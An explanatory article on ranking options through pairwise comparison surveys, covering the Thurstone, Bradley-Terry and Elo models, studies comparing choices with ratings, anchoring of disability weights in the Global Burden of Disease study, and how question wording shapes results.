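# Pairwise comparison surveys: ranking many options with Thurstone, Bradley-Terry and Elo models

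## What a pairwise comparison survey is

A pairwise comparison survey ranks a list of options, such as ideas, values, tasks, brands of coffee or AI models, by asking people to choose between two at a time. Respondents answer the same question repeatedly, each time about a different pair. The organiser collects hundreds or thousands of these choices, fits a statistical model to them to get a score for each option, and ranks the options by score. Often the organiser then uses the ranking to make a selection, such as the top ten of 300 proposals.

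*Wiki Surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2015) describes a survey of this kind that the New York City Mayor's Office started in October 2010 for the city's sustainability plan. The office wrote 25 ideas and put them on a website, All Our Ideas, where visitors chose which of two ideas would do more to make the city greener. For example, a visitor might choose between opening schoolyards as public playgrounds and planting trees where asthma rates were high. After each answer the site drew another pair at random, and visitors could stop whenever they liked. They could also add their own ideas, which joined the pool once the office approved them. Surveys like this are called wiki surveys because respondents help write them. In about four months, 1,436 people gave 31,893 responses and proposed 464 ideas.

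If the office had approved every proposal, the pool would have held 489 ideas, which make 119,316 possible pairs. The average respondent answered about 22 times, and most pairs would have had no votes. The procedure therefore needs a model to build a ranking from comparisons that different people made between different ideas. Salganik and Levy used one to estimate how much each respondent valued each idea, including ideas the respondent had never seen. They then summarized the estimates in one score per idea, which is the chance, from 0 to 100, that it would beat another randomly chosen idea for a randomly chosen respondent.

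The New York site let people answer that they couldn't decide, but many surveys don't. In a forced-choice question, respondents must pick one of the two options and can't declare a tie, answer "it depends" or skip the question.

### An example with three options

A much smaller example survey has three options, A, B and C, and 60 votes on each pair. A beats B by 36 votes to 24, A beats C by 45 to 15, and B beats C by 40 to 20.

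| Option | Votes won against A | Votes won against B | Votes won against C | Total won | Comparisons | Win share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 36 | 45 | 81 | 120 | 67.5% |
| B | 24 | – | 40 | 64 | 120 | 53.3% |
| C | 15 | 20 | – | 35 | 120 | 29.2% |

An option's win share is the fraction of its comparisons that it wins. Here the win shares give a clear ranking, which is sound because every option met every other option equally often. But a win share also depends on which opponents an option faces. If the organiser added a very weak fourth option and compared it with the other three, the win shares of A, B and C would all rise, even though nobody had changed their mind about them.

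The problem gets worse when options have faced different opponents. Suppose opinion is the same as before, but the website shows A against B 60 times, B against C 300 times, and never shows A against C. A again wins 36 of its 60 votes, a win share of 60%. B wins 24 votes against A and, still winning two times in three, 200 against C, for a total of 224 out of 360, or 62.2%. B now ranks above A because it faced a weak opponent more often, even though most people who compared A and B chose A.

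Chess tournaments have the same problem. The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo addressed it in a 1929 paper (sometimes dated 1928), which appeared in English much later as *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (Zermelo, 2001). He accepts that counting wins produces a good ranking when all players meet equally often, but finds that it "fails completely" for a tournament that breaks off early, when some have played more games than others. In a commentary on the paper, *Introductory note to 1928*, the statistician Mark Glickman recounts that Zermelo also proved that when everyone plays everyone equally often, ranking by wins gives the same order as ranking by the strengths his model assigns, so long as no group of players has won every game against the rest. A model would therefore leave the order unchanged for the 180 votes in the table, but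 would put A back on top in the lopsided version.

A statistical model gives each option a score so that the difference between two scores predicts which option wins a comparison. Unlike a win share, a score accounts for which other options an option was compared with.

Giving each option a single score assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The majorities in the table follow this pattern. If C had beaten A, the three results would have formed a circle, and no set of scores could have reproduced it, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

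### From vote splits to distances

The Thurstone, Bradley-Terry and Elo models differ in their mathematics but share the idea that choices are noisy and that the amount of disagreement between them indicates how far apart the options are.

In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, the psychologist Louis Thurstone imagines that 90% of judges call crime A worse than crime B, while only 55% call B worse than crime C. A and B must then lie much further apart on a scale of seriousness than B and C do. An organiser can measure these gaps because some people disagree with the majority, and fewer do so when the gap is wide. If everybody always agreed, each comparison would reveal only the order.

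In the three-option survey, A wins 60% of its votes against B, B wins 67% against C, and A wins 75% against C. So A and B are the closest pair and A and C are the furthest apart, as expected if the three options sit on a line with B in between. Fitting a model means finding the positions on the line that most closely reproduce all the vote splits at once.

This also makes it possible to compare options that no respondent saw together. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) analyses a taste test in which tasters made 372 comparisons among four variations of one product, but nobody compared the third with the fourth. Tasters preferred the third variation to the first 72% of the time, and the fourth to the first 60% of the time. They preferred the third to the second 27% of the time, and the fourth to the second 19% of the time. The third did better in both cases, and the strengths that Bradley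 estimated imply that tasters would prefer it to the fourth about 62% of the time. This prediction depends on the assumption that all four variations differ along a single dimension.

Someone who compares the same two handwriting samples on different days will not always prefer the same one, because each sample looks a little better on some occasions than on others. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone models this noise by giving each option a typical value for the observer, with its momentary value scattered around that in a bell curve. The observer prefers whichever option has the higher value at that moment. The physicist Arpad Elo reasoned in the same way about chess. In *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978), he observes that a player has good days and bad days, and that a weaker player on a good day can match a stronger one on an off day.

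Bradley and his co-author Milton Terry gave each option a strength, without any such explanation behind it, and had the two strengths in a pair determine the odds. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect about two dozen arguments that lead to this model, several of which start from assumptions like Thurstone's. They note that in practice it usually gives results very similar to those of Thurstone's model.

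The reasoning about momentary values concerns one person who answers many times, but a survey usually has many people who each see a pair once, if at all. Thurstone pointed out this weakness himself. To apply the reasoning to a group, he had to assume that opinions cluster around a common middle, with extreme views rarer than moderate ones. He thought this safe enough unless the group "is split in some curious way" by prejudices. But groups do split, and the 36 to 24 vote for A over B would produce the same table and the same scores whether all 60 people waver and lean slightly towards A, or 36 will always want A and 24 will always want B.

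### Where the method comes from

Before Thurstone, comparing things in pairs was a technique of psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli. An experimenter who knew the true weights of two cylinders would ask someone which felt heavier. In 1927, Thurstone extended the method to attributes with no known physical measure, such as excellence of handwriting. He required only that people could think of the attribute in terms of "more" or "less".

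The crime survey, published the same year, applied this. Thurstone listed 19 offences, from vagrancy to homicide, and printed all 171 possible pairs for 266 students at the University of Chicago. The students were told to underline the more serious offence in each pair, and to guess if the two seemed equally serious, which makes this a forced choice in the strict sense. Almost everyone complied, and no pair had more than five omissions. Some students in the preliminary trials had not known what all the offences were, so Thurstone handed out a sheet of definitions.

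Thurstone then turned the percentages into positions on a scale, with vagrancy, the mildest offence, at zero. To check the scale, he calculated the percentages that the positions implied. The positions of seduction and forgery implied that 83% of students would call seduction the worse offence, and 82% had done so. Other pairs fitted less closely, and a few were off by 8 or 9 percentage points. This is a respectable fit for a scale that reduces 171 percentages to 19 positions and a measure of spread for each.

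When asked to compare the two directly, 56% of the students thought homicide more serious than rape. Yet rape ranked first on the scale and homicide second, because the scale positions also depend on the comparisons with all the other offences, and rape scored higher in those. Thurstone suspected that the discrepancy might be due to unreliable data. That is plausible, since 266 people with no real preference would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in twenty. But a ranking from scores can contradict a direct vote between two of its options even when both are perfectly reliable.

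About 70 years later, the psychologist Mark Stone gave the same pairs and definitions to 260 college students. In *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited* (2000), he reports that homicide now ranked as the most serious offence and vagrancy still ranked as the least. The clearest outlier was bootlegging, which had seemed more serious to students during Prohibition. Stone finds the similarity between the two scales remarkable, but the correlation of 0.51 can also be read as moderate, since one set of scores accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other. The scores describe how particular groups of students judged these offences at particular times. Thurstone claimed no more than that, and allowed that the students' judgments might be quite wrong by some objective standard.

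Zermelo came to the subject from chess and tested his method on the New York masters' tournament of 1924. According to *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes* (David and Edwards, 2001), statisticians noticed his paper only in the mid-1960s, though Glickman found a brief citation from 1955. Bradley and Terry had published the same model in 1952, apparently without knowing of Zermelo's work, and it still carries their names.

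Bradley's interest came from taste tests. Tasters get tired, and Bradley explains that people judge smells and flavours more easily when they have few samples in front of them. A small example in the 1952 paper compared roast pork from pigs on three different diets. Two judges each made 15 comparisons, five for every pair of diets. The first judge chose the first diet in one of its ten comparisons, and the second judge chose it in seven. Pooling their votes hid this disagreement, because the three diets then won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons each, which looks like near indifference.

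Elo contributed a rating system that updates players' scores after new results without recalculating all earlier games. A score moves more when a result was unexpected. In 1959 the United States Chess Federation asked a committee under Elo to revise its ratings, and from 1960 it rated its members by his method. The World Chess Federation followed in 1970. Glickman traces the system back to Zermelo's model, although Elo's book starts from bell-shaped variation in performance, which is closer to Thurstone's approach.

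Thurstone's students worked through 171 pairs on paper, but a website can remove most of that labour by giving each visitor a few pairs and combining the answers with everyone else's. The survey website All Our Ideas grew out of a conversation between the sociologist Matthew Salganik and the president of Princeton's student government about how to find out what students wanted. Its *About this project* page dates the first survey to November 2008 and the public launch to February 2010. The Citizens Foundation, which now maintains the software, reports a total of 30,957 surveys and more than 69 million votes since 2010 on its *All Our Ideas* page.

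AI developers and researchers have since adopted the same methods. Arena, a website that ranks AI models by its users' votes, computes its leaderboard with the Bradley-Terry model, according to its *FAQ*. Some researchers now ask AI models to choose between two options to find out what the models prefer.

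## Deciding whether to ask for choices or ratings

An organiser can rank a list by asking people to choose between two options at a time, rate each option on a scale, put the whole list in order, pick the best and worst of a handful, or say how many times better one option is than another. These formats differ in how much effort an answer takes and how much the organiser learns from it.

### What each format costs and yields

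On a rating scale, often called a Likert scale, respondents give each option a number, such as from 1 for "very weak" to 7 for "very strong". Rating ten options takes ten answers, and each answer gives some absolute information, since a 2 means the respondent thinks little of the option, whatever else is on the list. But respondents have to decide what each number means and use it consistently. One person's 5 may be another's 3, and several options often end up with the same number. *Why rate when you could compare?* (Clark, Howard and colleagues, 2018) adds that conscientious raters have to keep track of their earlier ratings, and that small children and others with a weak grasp of number lines can struggle with the scale.

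Respondents choosing between two options don't have to use a scale or remember their earlier answers. However, ten options make 45 pairs, and each answer shows only which of two options the respondent prefers.

Someone who ranks all ten options settles all 45 pairs. This is hard work, since even an efficient sorting method can take 25 two-way comparisons. A full ranking also hides hesitation, because a list can't place A above B, B above C and C above A. The answers therefore look transitive even if the same person would have contradicted themselves in separate choices.

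In a best-worst question, which market researchers call MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling), respondents see four or five options and pick the best and the worst. If someone shown A, B, C and D picks A as best and D as worst, those two picks give the organiser the results of five of the six pairs, all except B against C. Because the five results come from a single reading, they provide less information than five independent answers would. The format works best when the options are short enough to read four at a time.

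A ratio question asks how many times better one option is than another. The answer shows which option is better and by how much, but ratio questions take the most thought, and people who agree on which option is better may still give ratios that differ tenfold.

### Studies that compare choices with ratings

Ratings seem to contain all the information in choices and more, since anyone who rates A at 5 and B at 3 has also shown that they prefer A. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this argument in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 workers. Some workers, picked at random, answered with numbers, such as the ages of people in photographs. The others said which of two items had the higher number. Shah and colleagues then converted the numerical answers into choices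 and counted the errors in both groups.

| Task | Errors in choices | Errors in numbers | Median time, choices | Median time, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
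| Quality of product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

The search results and taglines have no correct answers, so "errors" there means disagreement between workers. Choices did better in all seven tasks, which suggests that people don't compare two things by scoring each one and subtracting. The time savings are harder to interpret because the choice version presented the same questions in pairs, so workers may have given only about half as many answers.

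Fewer errors per answer don't necessarily make choices the better format, because a choice carries less information than a rating. Shah and colleagues therefore also calculated the worst-case error in the final scores under the best possible estimation method. With ratings, the average squared error per option is dσ²/n, where d is the number of options, n the number of answers and σ the standard deviation of the noise in a rating. With choices that follow the Thurstone model, the error grows with d and shrinks with n in the same way, so a longer list or a bigger sample favours neither format. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) concludes that the better format depends only on the noise in each and on how widely the options are spread.

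The theorem is too loose to give the break-even point, since its upper and lower limits for choices differ by a factor of at least 400,000. A simpler calculation gives a usable benchmark if we assume that the options are close together and that people choose by comparing two private ratings, each as noisy as the ones they would have written down. The organiser then needs about 57% more choices than ratings (a factor of π/2) for the same precision, because a choice shows which private rating was higher but not by how much. To break even, the choice format must reduce the noise in people's judgement of each option by about a fifth. Whether it does depends on the task, and Shah and colleagues advise organisers to try both formats first on a few items with known answers.

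Clark and colleagues had the same people use both formats. They showed 56 students in Bristol photographs of 82 men with blurred faces. Each student rated every man's strength from 1 to 7 and also made 82 choices about which of two men was stronger. Another 96 people did the same online. The researchers had measured the men's grip strength and body size, so they could check how closely each kind of score tracked real strength. The table gives the correlations.

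| Score | Grip, students | Body size, students | Grip, online | Body size, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Elo rating | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Mean Elo rating | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Bradley-Terry score | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.62 |

The differences were small, and the average ratings correlated at 0.96 or more with the mean Elo and Bradley-Terry scores. A single Elo calculation was the least stable method because its result depends on the order of the answers. When Clark and colleagues shuffled the students' answers 100 times, the correlation with grip strength varied between 0.35 and 0.49. Averaging the Elo ratings over the shuffles removes this variation. Computing the mean Elo ratings took 3 seconds, compared with 17 minutes for the Bradley-Terry scores with the software they used.

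Choices took about two thirds as long as ratings (636 milliseconds against 996), although the abstract describes them as "2/3 quicker". The pictures had also been on the screen for two seconds before the question appeared, and if that time is included, a choice took only 12% less time than a rating.

More importantly, choices may require fewer respondents than ratings. Choices from the first 28 students correlated with grip strength and body size (0.41 and 0.60) about as well as ratings from all 56. This result comes from a single split of one group, so it is weak evidence that choices generally halve the sample needed. Ratings were as repeatable as choices. Students' and online participants' average ratings correlated at 0.98, and the mean Elo ratings calculated from their choices correlated at 0.97.

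Choices seem to have a clearer advantage when people are judging a matter of taste. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts both rate and compare Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three categories of 50 paintings. On a measure of agreement from 0 to 1, the experts' rankings scored 0.795 when based on choices and 0.697 when based on ratings. Each expert made 3,060 choices but only 250 ratings, which would favour choices, but Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they gave both formats the same number of judgements. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also reports that eight people judging how well captions fitted images answered faster and more consistently when they made choices.

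When the respondents are language models, ratings can work better than choices if each rating is an average over the model's possible answers. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had models judge political texts, for example on how negative a campaign advert was. When the models gave scores from 1 to 9, most scores fell on a few numbers, and two-way choices produced better measurements. But a language model also assigns a probability to each possible score. The average of the scores, weighted by these probabilities, was more accurate than the choices, even though the reference scores came from people's two-way choices.

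### What choices leave out

Suppose everyone in the three-option survey described earlier thinks A, B and C are all terrible. A could still beat B by 36 votes to 24 and come top. The models use only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of their predictions. The scores therefore have no zero point that separates good options from bad ones, and the organiser can't tell from them whether the winner is worth having.

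This affects one of the results in favour of choices. *Crowdsourcing Subjective Annotations Using Pairwise Comparisons Reduces Bias and Error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) simulated 100 people sorting 512 items into two classes, such as toxic and harmless internet comments. In one procedure, three people voted on whether each item was toxic, and the majority decided. In the other, people chose the more toxic of two items, and every item with an above-average Elo rating counted as toxic.

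Choices did better when people had very different thresholds for saying yes, since a choice involves no threshold. They did worse when people often couldn't tell two items apart. When people disagreed about how toxic each item was, the procedures did equally well with equal numbers of answers. Choices did better only when the researchers added more of them while keeping the verdicts at three per item. But the simulation defined a toxic item as one above the average, the only boundary that can be found from choices alone. If only 5% of the comments were toxic, the same procedure would still label about half of all the comments toxic.

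Scores from different surveys also aren't on the same scale. An idea that scores 80 out of 100 in a survey like New York's might score only 40 against stronger ideas in another. An organiser who runs separate surveys about parks and transport therefore can't use the scores to compare the best idea from each.

The models estimate how strongly people prefer one option from how consistently they choose it. If 100 people choose between $100 and $101, all of them will take the $101, and the model will place the two sums very far apart, although nobody cares much about a dollar. A choice between two careers might split 100 people evenly, and the model would then place the careers close together, even if everyone cared a great deal about which one they got.

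### Ways to restore a scale

The simplest fix is to add an anchor, an option with a known meaning such as "do nothing". On balance, respondents prefer any option that scores above this anchor to doing nothing. Some comparisons with the anchor need to have close votes, though, because unanimous votes show only the order. Using the same anchor in two surveys gives them a common zero, and a second shared anchor also gives them a common unit.

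Another solution is to collect a few ratings alongside the choices. Suppose two options have scores of −1 and 1 from the choices, and average ratings of 2 and 4 out of 5. A straight line through these points converts a score of 0.5 into a rating of 3.5. Zhao and colleagues instead fitted an S-shaped curve, which keeps every result between 1 and 5, using paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. The curve put the paintings on the rating scale in the order determined by the choices. This also allowed comparisons between categories, which the experts had never compared directly.

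Ratio questions directly measure how far apart options are in value. *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions* describes Nuño Sempere's Utility Function Extractor, a small web application that asks users how many times more valuable one item is than another. In one example, a user valued a second research document at about 50 times the first, and a third at 100 times the second. Those answers imply that the third is worth about 5,000 times the first, but the user put it at about 1,000 times.

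The application could instead have asked the user to compare every item with one fixed reference. That would have been simpler, but it would not have revealed the discrepancy, and a different reference might have produced different values. Contradictory answers can also be useful. If someone says that A is worth twice B, B is worth ten times C, and A is worth 100 times C, the organiser at least knows the order and can estimate that A is worth between 20 and 100 times C.

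The numbers are rough, however. A user who had valued the same items in an earlier version of the application gave fairly different answers the second time. The application also assumes that every item has positive value, because "ten times better" has no clear meaning when one of the items does harm. It chooses its questions with a sorting method that infers some preferences instead of asking about them, so it can't detect circular preferences.

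### How the Global Burden of Disease study anchored its choices

The international Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much health people lose to each disease and injury. Its researchers give each condition a disability weight from 0 (full health) to 1 (equivalent to death) so that they can add years of illness to years lost through early death. Ten years with a condition weighted 0.2 count as much as two lost years of life.

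Early disability weights came from small groups of experts. A forum post, *Disability Weights*, describes how a panel in Geneva agreed on weights for 22 conditions and then placed several hundred others by comparison. The panel discussed "person trade-offs". *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* gives the example of comparing the value of extending healthy people's lives with the value of extending the lives of people with a disabling condition. Critics objected to the ethics of such questions and to the reliance on health professionals.

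For the 2010 edition, *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) surveyed the public instead. Interviewers questioned 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 took part online. Respondents read short descriptions of two people with different health problems and said which person was healthier, a question that people with little or no schooling could answer. Salomon and colleagues wanted to measure loss of health rather than loss of wellbeing, which also depends on things like family support and disability insurance.

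Salomon and colleagues fitted a version of the Thurstone model to 379,492 choices covering 220 conditions. This gave the distances between the conditions, but not where full health and death lie on the same scale. To find those positions, they also asked some of the online respondents to compare the benefits of life-saving and disease-prevention programmes. As an invented example, if people think preventing 5,000 cases of an illness is as valuable as preventing 1,000 deaths, the illness has a weight of 0.2. They estimated weights for 30 conditions from these answers, then used the relation between those weights and the choice-based scores to convert all 220 scores to weights.

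Some of the new weights differed sharply from the old ones. Blindness fell from 0.60 to 0.20 and infertility from 0.18 to 0.01, while acute low back pain rose from 0.06 to 0.27. Complete hearing loss received 0.033, so 30 years of deafness counted about as much as one lost year of life. Each survey's scores correlated at 0.9 or more with the pooled scores, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. Salomon and colleagues saw this as strong evidence that people across cultures judge health in similar ways.

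Critics argued that "healthier" has no clear meaning when the problems are as different as blindness and depression. In everyday language, they said, someone with flu is ill but someone who has lost a leg may be healthy, which could bias the answers against some conditions and in favour of others. They also objected that nobody had validated the conversion to a 0 to 1 scale, that the descriptions were flawed, and that the researchers had overstated the international agreement. *The impact of social and psychological consequences of disease* summarises an older objection, that health and welfare are inseparable because the same symptom can be a minor problem in one society and disabling in another.

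Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015), in *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*, responded with a survey of 30,660 people in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. Where the descriptions stayed the same, adding the new answers barely changed the weights (the old and new figures correlated at 0.992). But the critics were right about the descriptions. When the researchers mentioned that deafness makes it hard to communicate and relate to other people, the weight for complete hearing loss rose from 0.033 to 0.215. Blindness was about six times as bad as complete deafness in the 2010 weights, but slightly less bad in the revised ones. The revision also blurs the line between health and welfare, since the word "healthier" was supposed to exclude relationships with other people.

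The reply did less to defend the anchoring. Many European respondents seemed to have answered the questions about health programmes at random, so Salomon and colleagues discarded those answers and kept the earlier ones. As they acknowledged, the whole scale still depended on a small number of answers from a self-selected online sample. The household interviews in 2010 had not included these questions. The agreement between countries therefore doesn't show that people agree on how bad illnesses are compared with death, only on how illnesses compare with one another.

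Researchers have since tried other anchors. Ock, Ahn and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea*, included "full health" and "being dead" among the options. Haagsma and Charalampous (2024), in *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, asked 3,994 people only to compare pairs and used a flexible regression to put the results on the 0 to 1 scale. Choices between illnesses alone can't show where death falls on that scale, so this kind of conversion has to take its end points from another source.

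National surveys also support some of the doubts about agreement. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* reports that weights from 37,318 respondents correlated highly with the global weights, but that 55 of the 226 differed by more than a factor of two. Even a very large sample can produce implausible weights. Hampton, Haigh and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to the editor*, point out that weights based on 468,541 respondents in China imply that complete hearing loss is better than severe hearing loss.

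### When to use each format

- Use two-way choices when the list is long, each person will give only a few answers, and the order matters more than whether any option is good enough.
- Add an anchor option or a few ratings when the organiser also has to decide whether the top options are worth having, or wants to compare several surveys.
- Use ratings when respondents share a clear idea of what the numbers mean, or when an absolute standard matters more than fine differences in rank.
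- Use a full ranking when there are only about five to seven options and everyone knows all of them.
- Use best-worst questions when the options are a few words long and respondents are willing to read four or five at a time.
- Use ratio questions when a few careful respondents need amounts, for example to divide a budget, and every option has positive value.

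## Writing the question: how often, how good or how important

The instruction shown with every pair determines what the scores measure. The statistical models use only the record of which option people picked, so they will produce a ranking whether people were picking the better option, the more common one or the more urgent one. If respondents understood the question in a way the organiser didn't intend, the organiser can't tell from the scores.

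### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose an organiser wants to know what makes people's lives go well, and one of the pairs is a reunion with old friends and a good cup of coffee. The organiser could ask at least four questions about it:

- Which happens more often?
- Which would you like to happen more often?
- Which is better when it happens?
- Which adds more to your life in total?

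A frequency wording asks which option happens, or would be used, more often, while a desirability wording asks which option is better or more wanted. The two can get opposite answers from the same respondent, even if her life and values stay the same. Suppose she has one reunion a year, worth 50 points to her, and one coffee a day, worth 1 point. She would pick coffee under a frequency wording and the reunion under a desirability wording. Coffee also adds about seven times as much in total, because the daily coffees add up to 365 points a year.

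"Which would you like to happen more often?" is a desirability wording, even though it includes "more often", and the answer depends on how much of each option people already have. Our respondent would probably choose the reunion, because a second coffee on the same day would give her little extra pleasure. Someone who sees old friends every weekend but can't get a decent coffee at work might choose the coffee, even if both people would get equal pleasure from a first reunion and a first coffee. The scores then partly measure what people are short of, which helps an organiser decide what to provide more of but misleads one who wants to know which things are best.

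The same question also leaves unclear how much more of each is meant. One extra reunion adds 50 points, and one extra coffee adds at most 1. Doubling the number of reunions also adds 50 points, but doubling the number of coffees could add as many as 365.

Asking which option is more important doesn't remove the ambiguity. *Rating and ranking preparedness characteristics important for veterinary workplace clinical training* (2023) describes a survey in which veterinary students and their workplace supervisors compared 91 characteristics, two at a time, and chose which one was more important for a veterinary student to be prepared for workplace clinical training. Specifying the person and the purpose rules out many misreadings. But if one option is a skill that students use every day but could manage without, and the other is a skill they need once a year in an emergency, respondents still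 have to decide whether frequent use makes a skill more important.

### What a mixture of readings does to the ranking

The example now has two more options, a dinner out and a film at the cinema. In this hypothetical survey, all respondents have the same lives and values, compare every pair and make no mistakes. The organiser asks, "Which matters more to you?" Some respondents judge a single occasion and others the total over a year.

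| Option | Value each time | Times a year | Total a year | Win share if all judge one occasion | Win share if all judge the total | Win share if half do each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reunion | 50 | 1 | 50 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Dinner | 10 | 30 | 300 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Film | 5 | 20 | 100 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Coffee | 1 | 365 | 365 | 0% | 100% | 50% |

If respondents are split evenly between the two readings, dinner comes first, although it is second under both. It stays first as long as between a third and two thirds of respondents judge single occasions. Two groups with identical lives and values could therefore produce different winners because more people in one group judge single occasions.

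The reunion and the coffee also end up with the same score, although every respondent finds the choice between them easy.

A single respondent can also mix the readings, by judging some pairs on frequency and others on value, or by weighing both in each choice.

### Evidence that people mix how common something is with how good it is

The word "normal" shows this blending clearly. In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe randomly assigned 92 people to three groups and asked about 20 subjects, such as hours of television watched a day. One group estimated the average amount, another gave the ideal amount, and the third gave the normal amount.

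| Subject | Average | Ideal | "Normal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 4.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Lies told a week | 24.3 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| Servings of vegetables a month | 34.8 | 67.7 | 52.0 |
| Books read a year | 10.1 | 26.2 | 9.9 |
| Percentage of middle-school pupils bullied | 27.6 | 2.3 | 27.3 |

In 14 of the 20 subjects, the normal amount fell between the average and the ideal, but how far it shifted toward the ideal varied a lot. The number of lies people considered normal was much closer to the ideal than to the average, but the number of books they considered normal was no higher than the average. Bear and Knobe chose subjects where they expected the average and the ideal to differ, so the results don't show how often the problem arises in an ordinary list.

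A later experiment tested whether the ideal causes the shift. Bear and Knobe invented a hunting tool, the "stagnar", and showed 302 people pictures of 100 stagnars of different lengths, each with a grade for how well it worked. They varied both the average length and the best length. People asked to set a slider to a normal length were influenced by both. People asked to set it to an average length followed the average and were not drawn towards the best length. This suggests that people can keep frequency and value apart when the instruction names one of them, but that words like "normal" invite them to combine the two. That is encouraging for survey writers, who can choose the wording.

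Evidence about personality is less consistent. According to Wikipedia's *Social-desirability bias*, the psychologist Allen Edwards had one group of students rate how desirable various traits were, and a second group say which traits described them. The second group was more likely to claim the more desirable traits. An organiser who asks "Which do you do more often?" may therefore get answers about what people think they should do, though the correlation alone doesn't prove this, since people may really develop the traits they admire. *Desirability Judgments and Self-Reports as Predictors of Social Behavior* reports that on five personality scales, people's self-descriptions were generally unrelated to their judgments of what was desirable, with a few striking exceptions.

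Thurstone's survey of crimes raises a similar question, because he asked students which of two offences was more serious. They could have taken "more serious" to mean worse each time it happens, or a bigger problem for society, which depends on how common the offence is. Later research shows that people combine at least two judgments when they call a crime serious, but it does not show that frequency is one of them. Warr (1989), in *What Is the Perceived Seriousness of Crimes?*, analysed questionnaires from 336 Dallas residents and found that they distinguished how wrong a crime is from how much it harms the victim. When they considered a crime more wrong than harmful, their judgment of its seriousness followed how wrong they thought it was.

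*Public Perceptions of the Seriousness of Crime*, based on 1,278 responses to a 2014 Belgian survey, also concludes that the public reasons more about morality than about consequences. In *A Comparison of Public and Police Perceptions of the Seriousness of Crime*, Paoli reports that 2,528 residents of Flanders and 396 police officers both relied on wrongness and harm but weighted them differently. So two groups can rank crimes differently even if they agree on how wrong and how harmful each one is.

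Warr, Meier and Erickson (1983), in *Norms, Theories of Punishment, and Publicly Preferred Penalties for Crimes*, treated the perceived frequency of offences and their seriousness as separate possible reasons for the punishments people prefer. Measuring the two separately doesn't show whether respondents' judgements of one influenced their judgements of the other.

The experiments on "normal" used numerical estimates, and the trait studies used ratings and self-descriptions. A direct test for pairwise surveys would randomly split respondents into two halves and show both the same pairs, asking one half about frequency and the other about desirability. None of these studies did that, so an organiser can't learn from them how far the two rankings would differ.

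### Choosing the better option or rejecting the worse one

In 1993 the psychologist Eldar Shafir tested another change of wording on two-way choices. He described two divorcing parents to 170 students. One was average in every respect. The other had a high income and a very close relationship with the child, but also travelled a lot for work and had minor health problems. When he asked which parent should get custody, 64% chose the second parent. When he asked other students which parent should be denied custody, 55% also chose the second.

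These two figures add up to 119%, but they would add up to about 100% if choosing and rejecting were exact opposites. Shafir proposed that people look for strengths when they choose and for weaknesses when they reject, so an option with plenty of both gets more than its share of votes under either question.

Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people online. Seven of the problems had two options. The table shows how many people chose, and how many rejected, the option with more strengths and more weaknesses.

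| Problem | Chosen, 1993 | Rejected, 1993 | Chosen, 2021 | Rejected, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent for custody | 64% | 55% | 54% | 48% |
| Holiday destination | 67% | 48% | 44% | 51% |
| Course to take | 75% | 35% | 55% | 41% |
| Lottery, first pair | 75% | 50% | 82% | 31% |
| Lottery, second pair | 77% | 40% | 85% | 33% |
| Ice cream flavour | 72% | 45% | 56% | 47% |
| Candidate in an election | 21% | 92% | 9% | 71% |

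Only the two lottery problems clearly reproduced Shafir's result. The election problem gave the opposite result, with a total of 80%, and so did an eighth problem with three lotteries. The other four showed no clear effect. FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, a list of attempts to repeat the finding, records that Many Labs 2, a large international project, also found a small effect in the opposite direction.

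Shafir and Cheek (2024) replied in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later* that the descriptions were out of date. They asked people to rate the parents' characteristics and found that several that had once seemed neutral, such as average working hours, now counted in a parent's favour. They wrote two new versions of the custody problem with characteristics that people currently saw as neutral, good or bad. In the first, 71% of those awarding custody chose the parent with more strengths and weaknesses, and 57% of those denying it chose the same parent, a total of 128%. The total for the second version was 119%. The effect therefore occurs with options built to produce it, but given the 2021 results, an organiser can't expect it in every pair with an uneven option.

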